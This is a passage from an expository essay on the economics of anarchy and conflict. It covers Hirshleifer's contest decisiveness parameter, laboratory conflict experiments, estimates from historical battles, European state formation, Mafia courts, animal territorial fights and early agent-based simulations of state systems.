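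Much of this result depends on their assumption that tiny invaders have a negligible chance of winning. The small rebel army that had a 9 percent chance against a ruler's force a hundred times larger at *m* = 0.5 would have only a 0.01 percent chance at *m* = 2. High decisiveness would therefore produce the negligible chance they assume, but Hirshleifer's condition for a lasting balance requires low decisiveness. The theories disagree more about whether small forces can ever do much against large ones than about how conquest works. The result also depends on using a single measure of strength, since a weaker society might otherwise survive by being good at something that its conqueror is not, such as fighting in mountains.

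The strongest society need not be a good one to live in. Levine and Modica show that a state can keep an inefficient bureaucracy because its officials turn goods that people would rather consume into free resources. They contrast this with Jeffrey Ely's model, in which people move voluntarily to places with better institutions and efficient societies win in the long run. Levine and Modica think that invasion has spread institutions more often than voluntary migration has.

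### How each change affects the balance

| Assumption in the 1995 model | Change | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio of the armies decides the outcome | The gap between them decides it | Rivals that arm lightly can keep a balance; if they arm heavily, one gains most of the land but the other keeps some |
| Every clash divides the land anew | Some clashes end in a draw | A lead grows or shrinks more slowly, with the same limit on *m* |
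| A leader's extra effort makes its rival's effort less effective | The rival can learn from or copy the leader | Probably more stable, though the model is static |
| Each contender acts alone | Threatened states form and change alliances | More stable, especially when *m* is above 1, if allies switch sides in time |
| Contenders fight in every round | They can settle, and war is destructive or risky | More stable, though they still arm |
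| No single war removes a rival | One victory can disable it for good | Less stable if contenders are patient, even when *m* is below 1 |
| Arms only divide the land | Arms also deter attack and make peace more expensive | Peace may hold only within a range of arms, or not at all |
| Ways of life never change | Conquest spreads customs, and tiny invaders almost never win | Less stable: one expansionary society usually dominates |

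## Laboratory experiments with human players

All these models assume that contenders know their best choice and make it. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people, often students, to play simplified versions of the games. The experimenter writes the contest success function into the software, so *m* is known, whereas researchers would have to estimate it for a real war. The experiments can therefore show whether people who face a given *m* arm, steal and make peace as the theory predicts, but not how decisive real fighting is.

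### Rich and poor players in pairs

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 people for *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*. According to Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, people met in pairs, some once and others repeatedly, and each person split an endowment between production and appropriation, as in the guns-and-butter game.

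The question in the title comes from the paradox of power, the tendency of poorer contenders to fight harder. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) predict that the richer side gains on the poorer one only when conflict is sufficiently decisive. For example, if one player has 60 units, the other has 20, and both make their best choices in the guns-and-butter model, the results are as follows.

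| Decisiveness | Guns, richer player | Guns, poorer player | Income, richer player | Income, poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| *m* = 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| *m* = 2 | 25.8 | 20 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| *m* = 4 | 27.7 | 20 | 25.4 | 6.9 |

When *m* is 1 or less, the poorer player matches the richer one's guns and income. Above 1, he has already put everything into guns and she pulls ahead. But the ratio of their incomes exceeds the three-to-one ratio of their endowments only when *m* is above about 3.4. In the valley, by contrast, the rich get richer as soon as *m* passes 1.

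Duffy and Kim report that people produced less when the technology favoured appropriation. Under some technologies, incomes were also less unequal than endowments. Both results support the theory's account of how people divide their effort. They give little evidence about whether anarchy lasts, because the better fighter in a pair won a larger share of the income but gained no control over the other player.

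Carter and Anderton (2001) gave the two sides different roles. A defender first divided an endowment between production and defence. An attacker saw this choice and then divided her own endowment between production and predation. Players alternated between the roles, and each defender met each attacker only once, so no lasting balance could form and nobody could become dominant. According to Duffy and Kim, the amount of predation changed when Carter and Anderton made predation more effective relative to defence.

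### Producers and predators in groups of ten

Duffy and Kim wanted to know what happens in larger groups, where cooperation is harder. In each of 30 rounds, ten students at the University of Pittsburgh chose whether to be producers or predators. Producers also chose what fraction of their time to spend on defence, and the average of their choices applied to all of them. If *D* is the ratio of defence time to production time, and *P* is the number of predators per producer, the producers keep the share

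$$\frac{D}{D+3.4P}$$

of what they make, and the predators divide the rest. This is the ratio formula with an exponent of 1 and an advantage of 3.4 for predators.

Under this rule, a predator earns 3.4/*D* times as much as a producer. If producers spend 70 percent of their time on defence, *D* is 2.33 and a predator earns 46 percent more than a producer. If they spend 80 percent, *D* is 4 and a predator earns 15 percent less, so nobody has a reason to become a predator.

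No single producer can raise the group's defence to 80 percent, and the players could not talk to one another. In the equilibrium that Duffy and Kim calculated, producers spend 70 percent of their time on defence, and seven of the ten players are predators. Each predator earns 60 cents a round and each producer 41 cents. A producer who switched to predation would earn only 38 cents, because there would be less to steal. If everyone produced, nobody would need defence and each would earn 6 dollars.

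In two of the three sessions, the players moved towards this equilibrium, although producers often spent too little on defence and so attracted too many predators. In the other session, average defence was only 29 percent in the last ten rounds. Twice in that session all ten players chose predation, so nobody produced or earned anything.

Duffy and Kim compare these rounds, in which all ten players were predators, to Hirshleifer's amorphy. The comparison is loose, because fish in the open sea still find food when none of them defends a territory, whereas ten predators with no producers have nothing to take. The collapse never lasted more than one round, since anyone who went back to producing would earn more. Duffy and Kim attribute the collapse partly to the lack of a core of regular producers. In each of the other two sessions, one player produced in all of the last ten rounds.

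They then ran three sessions with an eleventh player, the "agent", who represented a government. The agent set the level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles, and earned the same as a producer. In theory, the agent should set defence at 80 percent, and everyone else should then produce and earn $1.20 a round, more than twice the 54-cent average in the equilibrium without a government.

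The agents found this level after about ten rounds on average. In the last ten rounds they set defence at 79 percent on average, and the average number of predators fell to 0.57. Eight times, an agent cut defence to 70 percent, hoping the others would keep producing. Each time, four to eight of them turned to predation.

Anarchy mostly held in these groups, but players were poor under it, and a binding decision about defence made everyone better off. However, the experimenters appointed the agents, who could not tax anyone for their own benefit, so the results give little evidence about whether anarchy produces a ruler, or whether a ruler like King John would be as helpful. A predator also started each round with the same amount of time as everyone else, however much he had stolen, so a lead could not grow as it does in the valley.

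### Groups formed for protection

Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, let players organise their own protection. They wanted to see whether Nozick's process, in which protection groups compete until one includes everybody, would happen in a laboratory. They recruited 72 students at George Mason University for twelve sessions of six players. The players in each session shared 144 units, each receiving between 19 and 29 according to their score on a quiz, and could use each unit to earn money, attack or defend.

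An attacker with *o* offensive units succeeded against a target with *d* defensive units with probability *o*/(*o* + *d*), which is the ratio formula with *m* = 1. A successful attacker took one of the target's earning units and could turn it into a weapon, so winnings carried over, as in the valley. Attackers could not take weapons, and they had to wait 20 seconds between attempts. Each session lasted 40 minutes, but the players did not know this in advance.

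In six sessions, which Smith and colleagues named after Hobbes, players could chat publicly and give one another units. In the other six, named after Nozick, they could also form groups with a private chat. Group members automatically shared their defences and could lend one another offensive units.

Lending gave attackers economies of scale. Three players with four offensive units each, attacking a target with four defensive units, would each succeed half the time and together take an average of 1.5 units. If they combined their forces, they would succeed three-quarters of the time and take three units with each success, for an average of 2.25. But if the target belonged to a group of three with four defensive units each, the average would fall back to 1.5.

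Smith and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of all units that were earning money, averaged over the session.

| Session | Efficiency (percent) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes 1 | 60.6 | Players agreed a truce and kept it |
| Hobbes 2 | 88.2 | Players agreed an early truce and returned stolen units |
| Hobbes 3 | 11.6 | Plunder continued, with little chat |
| Hobbes 4 | 14.7 | One nearly silent player refused a truce |
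| Hobbes 5 | 13.7 | Four players agreed to a truce, but attacks continued |
| Hobbes 6 | 21.8 | Three players lost almost everything |
| Nozick 1 | 22.7 | Few groups formed, and a truce proposal came too late |
| Nozick 2 | 34.4 | Two groups of three agreed a truce |
| Nozick 3 | 17.6 | All six joined one group but kept plundering, and it dissolved |
| Nozick 4 | 26.7 | Two groups formed, and one grew to four members |
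| Nozick 5 | 13.3 | One group grew to five members and kept the sixth player out |
| Nozick 6 | 51.4 | The stronger group invited everyone in, and plunder stopped |

Groups did not make the players more cooperative. Average efficiency was 27.7 percent with groups and 35.1 percent without them, but with so few sessions the difference could easily be due to chance. Only Nozick 6 roughly followed the path Nozick described, with a well-organised group first plundering the others and then absorbing them.

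A stable balance can be very wasteful, so low efficiency is not a breakdown of anarchy in Hirshleifer's sense. In the guns-and-butter model, six equal countries at *m* = 1 would each put 83 percent of their resources into guns, leaving 17 percent for butter. The eight sessions without a full truce had an average efficiency of 18 percent. The two games have different rules, so the close match may be luck, but it suggests that the players were not unusually aggressive.

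At least eight of the 72 players fell to three units or fewer, which Smith and colleagues call termination. This is better evidence of breakdown. No player ended a session with everything, but the rules made that difficult. A lone attacker could make at most 120 attempts in 40 minutes, and the other five players together began with between 115 and 125 units, so even an attacker who always succeeded would barely have had time to take them all. Termination also cost a player only a few dollars, and another player could reverse it with a gift, which happened twice in Hobbes 6. A person or state facing real ruin would have more reason to fight hard or to accept a truce.

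The truces show that people can sometimes enforce peace among themselves, as Dowd argued against Hirshleifer. In Hobbes 1, one player proposed that "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them", and nobody attacked again. In Hobbes 2, a player broke the truce once, but the victim immediately took a unit back and the peace held. In Hobbes 4, a single holdout prevented a truce, although the others discussed making one without him.

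Talking alone does not explain these successes. Smith and colleagues based their design on Powell and Wilson's 2008 experiment on Hobbesian jungles, in which players could neither chat nor give units away. The average efficiencies of its eight sessions fell between those of Hobbes 3 and Hobbes 2, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the two experiments. Both experiments produced a range of outcomes under fixed rules, so the value of *m* did not by itself determine whether anarchy was peaceful or violent.

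### Fighting harder than the theory predicts

People in contest experiments often spend more on fighting than is best for them. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) had players choose between production and protection and then bargain. If they failed to agree, they entered a winner-take-all contest. The experiment varied the endowments and the contest success function. Most players over-invested in preparing for a fight, yet many compromised even when fighting would have paid them more.

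*Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* reports that groups spent much more on conflict than individuals did, and that both spent more than theory predicted. In theory, total spending should not depend on the size of the groups, because members of larger groups leave more of the fighting to one another. Towards the end of the experiment, groups' losses were 257 percent of the predicted level, or 869 percent when members could punish one another after seeing what each had contributed.

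Real people may shirk less than the members of the valley's tribes, particularly if they can punish shirkers. This weakens the argument that shirking helps anarchy last.

Overspending on fighting also makes Hirshleifer's second condition harder to meet. At *m* = 0.5, ten tribes can just survive if each spends the predicted 47 percent of its resources on fighting. If they spent 55 percent, each would earn 4.5 and fail. A crowded valley could therefore lose tribes that should survive under the formula, even though the border is stable.

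Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues extended the kind of conflict game that Hirshleifer and Skaperdas developed by letting players act after a conflict and, in some versions, meet again. Players who met repeatedly put considerably less effort into appropriation, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. These groups often stopped only after substantial early conflict, and they first had to send costly signals of their intentions.

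### When winnings carry over

*Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports an experiment in which six players compete for chickens. In one version, players can use patronage, which means rewarding others for their support. Winning then makes later wins more likely, and the top-ranked player gets almost half of the chickens while the bottom-ranked player gets 2 percent. Without patronage, winning a chicken makes later wins less likely. The top player gets 20 percent and the bottom player 13 percent, both fairly close to the 17 percent each would get in an equal split.

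This change resembles the move from *m* below 1 to *m* above 1 in the valley, although it works through supporters rather than the contest formula. But the leaders did not take everything, and both the inequality and the advantage from earlier wins were smaller than the experiment's model had predicted. Real people may be less able or less willing to exploit a lead than the model's players.

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment in which two players earn money from a task over several rounds and can spend some of it on weapons, which accumulate. The player with more weapons can pay to strike, and a single strike almost eliminates the other's ability to earn and ends any chance of retaliation. A lead of one weapon is therefore decisive, as it would be in the ratio formula with an extremely high *m*.

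Abbink and colleagues nevertheless find that a balance of power is effective in keeping the peace. Hiding the weapons also strengthens deterrence, perhaps because a player who cannot see the other's stock cannot be sure of being ahead. Trade that benefits both players makes confrontation less likely but does not necessarily prevent a costly arms race. Peace in this experiment depends on neither player getting ahead, since it has no mechanism like the one that shrinks a lead in the valley at low *m*.

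None of these three designs compares different values of *m*. Smith and colleagues keep it at 1, *Ruling the Roost* changes patronage, and Abbink and colleagues give the whole advantage to the better-armed player. A direct test of Hirshleifer's limit would compare values of *m* on either side of 1, with two players fighting over land in every round and starting each round with the land they had won in the last.

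Thirty rounds, the number Duffy and Kim used, would be enough. If both players fought with the same intensity, a leader who started with 55 percent of the land would have about 90 percent after 13 rounds at *m* = 1.2, but almost exactly half at *m* = 0.8. The most informative value might be *m* = 1.5, where players who keep to a fixed intensity should move quickly towards dominance, while players who choose again each round and look only one round ahead should drift back towards equality. The result would help to show whether the limit for stable anarchy among human players is *m* = 1, as in Hirshleifer's steady-state model, or closer to 2.

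## Evidence from battles, states, criminal groups and animals

Researchers have to estimate *m* for real wars from records of how strong each side was and who won, and battles provide the clearest records. The histories of states, gangs and animal groups mostly show whether rivals coexisted or one took over, which is the outcome *m* is supposed to explain.

### Estimating decisiveness from battles

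Taking logarithms of the ratio formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = m\,\ln\frac{F_1}{F_2}$$

so *m* is the slope of the line that connects an army's advantage in strength with its odds of winning. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated this slope from 315 European battles, including 64 from the Thirty Years War and 108 from the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714). A compilation published in 1908 gives the winner, the loser and the number of troops on each side, from 1,000 men to 260,000.

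For each battle, Hwang chose at random which army to treat as side 1, because if side 1 were always the victor, the outcome would never vary. He found the slope that made the recorded outcomes most probable, adjusting for the particular armies and wars. As a check, he repeated the calculation counting every battle from both sides. He also used 188 observations from World War II, but these give only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", a score devised by the American military historian Trevor Dupuy that covers more than the number of troops.

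| Battles | Measure of strength | Estimate of *m* | Standard error | Chance of winning with a 2:1 advantage (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 European battles, one side chosen at random | Troops | 0.70 | 0.12 | 62 |
| The same battles, counted from both sides | Troops | 0.80 | 0.13 | 64 |
| 188 observations from World War II | Combat power | 3.42 | 0.68 | 91 |

The two estimates based on troops are below Hirshleifer's limit of 1, but not by a safe margin. The range within two standard errors is about 0.46 to 0.94 for the first and about 0.54 to 1.07 for the second.

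The ratio form fits the older battles much better than the difference form. With the best-fitting parameters for each, the recorded outcomes are about 300,000 times more probable under the ratio form. The difference form depends only on the difference in size between two armies, so it fits badly when armies vary so much in size. Hirshleifer suggested in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the ratio form suits armies that meet on a uniform battlefield with full information, and that the difference form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Guerrilla wars might therefore give a different result.

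Hwang concludes that only the World War II data show what Hirshleifer called the "tremendous advantage of being even just a little stronger than one's opponent". But the two data sets measure strength differently, so the rise from 0.70 to 3.42 need not mean that war became five times as decisive. A score that includes more of the factors that win battles will predict the winner better than a count of men, even if war itself has not changed. Military historians also made such assessments after the battles, and may have rated an army as stronger because they knew it had won.

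### Why the estimates could be wrong

Jia et al. (2013) explain that contest success functions are difficult to estimate in any field because researchers usually cannot observe effort. They instead use something they can count, such as troops, and leave out morale, intelligence and supplies. Random error of this kind usually makes the estimated slope too small. In a simple regression, if a third of the variation in the recorded force ratios were error, a true *m* of 1.05, above Hirshleifer's limit of 1, would produce an estimate of 0.70, below it.

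A general with half as many men as his enemy will also often refuse to fight unless he has better troops or a strong position. Smaller armies therefore win more of the recorded battles than they would if armies met at random, which again makes the estimate of *m* too low.

Another problem arises when events during a contest affect how hard each side tries. In a study of professional basketball, Hao Jia excluded games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players by then, and games from the last weeks of the season, when some teams had little left to play for (described in Jia et al.). A general who sends in his reserves only when he is losing causes the same problem, but few records of old battles are detailed enough to identify such cases.

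Statisticians sometimes correct for these errors with an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the effort but has no other connection with the outcome. Researchers have used rainfall this way to study civil wars, but it is a poor choice for battles because rain also makes the battlefield muddy, which can affect the outcome directly. Jia et al. also recommend studying contests between two individuals, since teams can suffer from poor coordination and free riding. Battles are fought by very large teams, and some of Hwang's involved several allied armies.

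Jia et al. also warn that researchers often cannot use data to distinguish between the ratio form, the difference form and a third version that assumes normally distributed luck. One survey they cite concluded that a convincing test would need an unrealistic amount of data. The ratio form clearly fits Hwang's battle data better than the difference form does, but he did not estimate the third version.

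### From a battle to a war

Even a perfect estimate for battles would not give the decisiveness of wars. Suppose two armies stay the same size, and the war ends when one of them has won *k* more battles than the other. Take any sequence of results that gives side 1 the war, and swap every win for a loss. The new sequence gives the war to side 2. Since the winner always has exactly *k* more wins than losses, the original sequence is $(p_1/p_2)^k$ times as likely as the swapped one, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of winning a single battle. Side 1's chance of winning the war is therefore

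$$\frac{p_1^k}{p_1^k+p_2^k} = \frac{F_1^{km}}{F_1^{km}+F_2^{km}}$$

This is the ratio form again, with *km* in place of *m*. If *m* = 0.7 for a battle and a side must be three victories ahead to win the war (*k* = 3), the decisiveness of the war is 2.1. An army twice as large as its enemy's wins 62 percent of the battles but 81 percent of the wars, because luck tends to cancel out over a long series. Even a required lead of two victories would raise decisiveness to 1.4. If rivals fought a separate war of this kind over every field in the valley, the border would be unstable, even though the decisiveness of each battle was well below Hirshleifer's limit.

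Häfner's *Clausewitz on Auctions* (2012) develops a more elaborate model in which opposing fighters compete in each battle as if in an auction, and the battles form a tug-of-war. This model also leads to a ratio formula for the war as a whole.

Other features of war make it less decisive than this calculation suggests. A defeated state can recruit another army or find an ally, so the armies do not stay the same size. A victory may also bring little land. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) describes how cannon could bring down medieval walls within hours, until Italian engineers designed low, brick-faced earthen bulwarks that withstood them. Winning a battle was then no longer enough to control a territory. The British soldier Roger Boyle observed in the 1670s that armies fought twenty sieges for every battle.

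Hwang reports that Dupuy studied 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more efficiently. Germany still lost the war to a coalition with far greater resources.

More destructive weapons do not necessarily make fighting more decisive. The Dupuy Institute reports Dupuy's finding that weapons have become steadily more lethal while average daily casualty rates in battle have fallen since 1600. If both sides have the better weapon, spread out and take cover, the weapon may hardly change the advantage of having the larger army.

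### Gunpowder, taxes and the size of states

Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, according to a 1975 count by the sociologist Charles Tilly. Many historians and economists have looked for the cause in warfare. Richard Bean argued in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) that military changes between 1400 and 1600, such as siege cannon, increased the size a state needed to defend itself. Skaperdas also holds that such changes affect the size of political units, and he suggests that *m* was higher in the Thirty Years War than in medieval Europe.

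The formula for the number of rivals a territory can support, $N = m + R(1-m)/y$, shows how a rise in *m* could have reduced the number of European states, but the count alone cannot prove that it did. Suppose Europe's resources, *R*, were 1,000 times *y*, the minimum a state needs to remain independent. The formula gives 500 states at *m* = 0.5 and 25 at *m* = 0.976. But it also gives about 25 if *m* stays at 0.5 and *y* rises twentyfold, and fortresses and standing armies did become much more expensive.

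Gennaioli and Voth distinguish between these explanations to some extent by examining how much having money helped a ruler win. In their model, rulers invest in tax collection and use the revenue to fight, and the winner takes over the loser's revenue. In a simplified example using the ratio formula, one ruler has a revenue of 80, another has 40, and a war would destroy a tenth of the total, leaving 108 for the winner.

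| Decisiveness of money | Richer ruler's expected revenue from war | Poorer ruler's expected revenue from war | Who wants to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0 | 54 | 54 | The poorer ruler |
| *m* = 1 | 72 | 36 | Neither |
| *m* = 2 | 86.4 | 21.6 | The richer ruler |

War tends to move revenue from large states to small ones and keep a continent divided when money has little effect on who wins, but it concentrates revenue when money has a large effect. In the second case, internally divided states, where a ruler must buy off or defeat local nobles before he can tax their districts, may stop trying to compete.

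European rulers could turn victories into strength. Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740 and more than doubled the taxes collected there. During the Seven Years War, Frederick the Great extracted enough from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania to pay for a third to a half of the war. This feedback makes a lead grow in the valley, and it was weaker for a medieval king whose conquered barons kept most of their local revenue.

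To test the model, Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer power won less than half of them, and a larger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650 the richer power won more often than its opponent, and its chances rose with its revenue advantage. A larger population had no systematic effect in either period.

The change around 1650 is less certain than this contrast suggests. The estimated coefficient on revenue rises from 0.45 before 1650 to 0.62 afterwards, but each estimate has a standard error of between 0.3 and 0.4, and the earlier one rests on only 38 battles. The data are therefore compatible with a large rise in the importance of money and with no rise at all. The coefficients also measure the effect of taxes on battles, so they are not estimates of *m* for troops.

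The evidence on taxation fits the model better. England's tax revenue per person rose from 1.5 days of an urban worker's wage in 1500 to 15.5 days in 1780, while the Ottoman Empire's fell from 1.7 days to 1.5. Poland had half of England's total revenue in 1500 and 5 percent of it in 1780, and its neighbours soon divided the whole country among themselves. The chance that tax pressure fell from one half-century to the next was higher after 1650 than before. It rose from 12.5 to 33 percent among more divided states and from zero to 12.5 percent among more cohesive ones. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether these correlations match their theory, and do not claim to have shown that military technology caused them.

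In a review of the economic history of war, Hoffman likewise argues that fiscal innovation and the capacity to tax played a large part in Europe's military success. On this view, armies grew partly because states learned to raise the money for them, so taxation may have changed the scale of war as much as war changed taxation.

Gunpowder alone does not easily explain the timing of the decline. Germany still had about 300 small territories in the late eighteenth century, more than three hundred years after cannon began to break down castle walls. Most of them disappeared between 1803 and 1815, during and after Napoleon's reorganisation. Until then they had belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, which had its own courts, so they did not live in pure anarchy. Scott Abramson, in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), used data on European states from 1100 to 1790 to argue that small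 states survived much better than the theory of war and scale predicts. He found that the growth of towns helped small independent states to form, because towns gave them money.

The number of states has since risen. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now, although weapons became far more destructive over the same period. Many of the new states came from the break-up of empires, and few could have defeated their former rulers in a conventional war, so their survival depends on more than the technology of fighting.

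### How often one power has taken over

In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues studied systems of states other than modern Europe, the usual example of a balance of power. They found no general tendency towards balance in eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, from the ancient Near East to East Asia and the Americas before European conquest. In most of the systems one power eventually became dominant, as Assyria did in the Near East, Rome in the Mediterranean and Qin in China.

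Seven large states in China fought and allied with one another for more than two centuries before one of them, Qin, conquered the other six in less than ten years, finishing in 221 BC. From the middle of the fourth century BC, Qin had registered its households, curbed its hereditary nobles and rewarded soldiers for success in battle. An observer in 300 BC, decades after these reforms began, could still have pointed to a long record of stability.

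Gennaioli and Voth list early China among the places where frequent war did not produce highly capable, centralised states. Qin's reforms make this doubtful and suggest that a state can gain a decisive advantage from better administration without new weapons.

Wohlforth and colleagues explain the outcomes partly by factors Hirshleifer left out. Threatened states often failed to combine because each hoped others would do the fighting, or because they disagreed about who the main threat was. They were also slow to copy a rival's successful reforms. A system could survive because a ruler who cannot govern distant provinces gains little from conquering them. New states entering from the edges of a system could also prevent any one power from controlling it.

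These cases suggest that dominance is a common outcome, as one would expect from Levine and Modica's theory of conquest. They are not enough to estimate its probability, because there are only eight systems and historians know most about regions where a large empire left buildings and archives. Whether a system counts as dominated also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Rome dominated the Mediterranean but had a powerful rival in Persia, so it counts as dominant only if the system excludes Persia.

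Dominance also did not always go to the richest or most advanced society. Skaperdas points to Central Asian peoples who repeatedly conquered wealthier states in China, India and the Middle East. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun saw such conquests as a cycle in which hardy warriors conquer a settled country, become comfortable there and fall to the next wave of warriors. Skaperdas attributes the Central Asian peoples' success partly to the advantage poor producers have in arming. If so, one power may replace another repeatedly without any change in *m*.

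### Courts and bosses in the American Mafia

Like the bootleggers of Prohibition Chicago, the American Mafia could not take its disputes to public courts, but it developed its own. Thompson's *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia* (2024) studies these courts using recently declassified FBI reports and a hand-collected data set.

Violence consumed the Mafia's resources, destroyed things its members valued and attracted the police. A member who started a fight bore only a small part of the harm from the investigation that followed, so he had too little reason to hold back. For example, if a member gains 10 by settling a dispute violently, and the investigation causes a loss of 50 shared equally among the 100 members of his family, he ends up 9.5 better off while the family as a whole ends up 40 worse off.

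The Mafia's solution was to put members under bosses. If a boss in the example receives a tenth of the family's earnings, he gains 1 from the member's victory but loses 5 from the investigation, so he will forbid the fight. Thompson argues that hierarchy and a sophisticated court system gave bosses the authority and the incentive to limit violence and use it judiciously. He attributes the organisation's long survival partly to these institutions.

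A leader who considers the whole group's income corrects both too little fighting and too much. In the valley, members of a tribe fight less than the tribe would like, and a chief with more control makes them fight harder. Individual mafiosi fought more than their family would like because they could keep the gains from a fight and share the losses, so the Mafia's bosses used their control to reduce fighting.

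Salvatore Maranzano won a gang war in New York in 1931 and tried to make himself supreme boss of the Mafia families, but rivals murdered him within months. The heads of the leading families then set up the Commission to settle disputes among themselves. This arrangement is closer to the agreement among equals discussed earlier than to rule by one leader.

The Mafia's peace is not a clean test of anarchy, however, because the police stood above all the families. Fear of attracting them gave every boss a reason for restraint that independent states do not have. The Mafia is also an unusual case because it survived, while gangs that destroyed themselves in feuds left fewer members to talk to the FBI. Without a measure of how much force each side used in its disputes, we cannot tell whether *m* was low or the courts kept the peace despite a high *m*.

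### Numbers, strength and home ground among animals

Hirshleifer treated both animal territories and elephant seal harems as spontaneous orders, although territories divide a resource among many holders and harems concentrate it in a few. Later researchers have studied what decides the fights behind such orders, especially whether numbers matter more than individual strength.

Many of them start from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 to describe losses in battle. If every fighter can attack any opponent, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies, and a group's strength is proportional to the square of its size. Under this *square law*, when ten fighters meet five equally skilled ones, about 8.7 of the ten are left when the last of the five falls. If fighters can only meet one at a time, as in a narrow passage, each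 side loses equal numbers and five of the ten survive. Strength then follows the *linear law* and is proportional to size.

The square law implies strong economies of scale in fighting. A group half the size of its rival needs members four times as effective to match it, but only twice as effective under the linear law. Hwang reports that Franks and Partridge (1993) used the square law to explain why army ants attack with large numbers of workers that are smaller than their prey. But when Plowes and Adams (2005) tested the law in staged battles between fire ants, a group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size, so numbers helped no more than individual prowess did.

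Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) used results from field experiments in which researchers played recorded calls to wild chimpanzees to simulate an intruder. A model based on the square law predicted when the chimpanzees were willing to approach. It also implied that a group should enter a fight between several animals on each side only when it outnumbers the other by about 1.5 to 1. This is evidence of when chimpanzees choose to fight, not of how often the larger side wins.

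Cassidy and colleagues (2015) observed fights between wolf packs in Yellowstone National Park. Larger packs tended to win, but packs with more adult males or more old wolves also had an advantage. The experience of a few animals could make up for smaller numbers.

The location of a fight can matter even more. Crofoot and colleagues (2008) tracked neighbouring groups of capuchin monkeys in Panama and found that each additional member raised a group's odds of winning by about 10 percent. Every 100 metres a group moved away from the centre of its own range lowered its odds by about 31 percent. A group would need about four more members to offset each 100 metres.

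This could explain stable territories without a low *m*. A group that pushes into its neighbour's land becomes weaker as it advances, while the neighbour becomes stronger as it falls back, and the border settles where the two effects balance. The valley lacks this mechanism because an army there fights equally well everywhere. Long-lasting animal borders are therefore poor evidence for Hirshleifer's first condition unless researchers have separated the effect of numbers from the effect of location.

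Elephant seals come closer to dominance. Le Boeuf and Peterson (1969) found that 4 percent of the males on Año Nuevo Island in California accounted for 85 percent of the matings. A high *m* in fights between bulls could produce this result, but so could modest differences in fighting success if females gather in a few places that a single bull can guard.

A bull's matings also do not make him stronger for the next fight, so his victories lack the feedback that makes dominance permanent in the valley. He stays ashore without eating for up to three months to guard his position, loses about a third of his weight, and has to fight for his place again the following winter.

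## Simulated populations, from rule-based states to language-model agents

Historians cannot observe how Europe or China would have developed with different weapons or mountains. Researchers can try such changes in an *agent-based model*, a computer simulation of many separate actors, or agents. They write rules for when an agent attacks and what the winner gets, then run the simulation many times with different random events. By changing one rule and repeating the runs, they can see how often one survivor takes over and which rules prevent it.

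### Elimination and neighbours

Hirshleifer's equations show where the division of land settles on average. A simulation can also include dozens of unequal actors, each fighting only its neighbours, and permanently remove any that fail.

A border that is stable in the equations is less safe when elimination is permanent. Take two tribes in the valley of 100 units, each needing an income of 5. In the equations, their border is stable at both *m* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.9, and both tribes earn more than the minimum. Now suppose that in every round accidents typically multiply or divide the ratio of their holdings by about 1.35, and that both tribes keep to their equilibrium fighting intensity. At *m* = 0.5, a tribe can survive on 7.5 percent of the land, and accidents will practically never push it that low. At *m* = 0.9, it needs 27.5 percent, and one of the tribes will fall below that after about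 twenty rounds on average.

Neighbours matter because larger states have less border to defend per province, an advantage that does not depend on weapons. On a square grid, a state of one province has four sides to defend, while a square state of 100 provinces has 40. If every province supplies one unit of resources, the small state has 0.25 units to defend each side and the large one has 2.5.

### States on a grid

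Political scientists have simulated international politics since at least the early 1960s. Pepinsky's *From Agents to Outcomes* (2005) cites studies from 1961 and 1963, and a 1977 model by Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka in which a state sometimes attacks a neighbour and conquers it if it wins. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll's *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990) used simulated states to examine whether the pursuit of power can preserve a system of many states.

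*Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* notes that most early work of this kind, including its own, used only a few runs. The share of runs that end with one survivor is therefore an uncertain estimate. If 6 runs out of 10 end that way, the true share could be between about 26 and 88 percent. If 120 out of 200 do, it is probably between 53 and 67 percent.

Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) starts with a grid of 20 by 20 tiny states. According to a review by the political scientist David Lazer, some are predators and the rest are content with what they have. In each period, every state receives a random quantity of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacks a neighbour when its total resources exceed the neighbour's by a set ratio, and conquers it when its resources on the spot exceed the neighbour's by a set ratio. This resembles the ratio formula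 with an extremely high *m*, since a slightly larger force can turn certain failure into certain success.

Cederman found that defensive alliances and a military advantage for defenders, which political realists expect to preserve a balance of power, made it more likely to fail. Both slow the growth of all predators, so once one has grown large enough to overcome the defences, no other large state exists to stop it.

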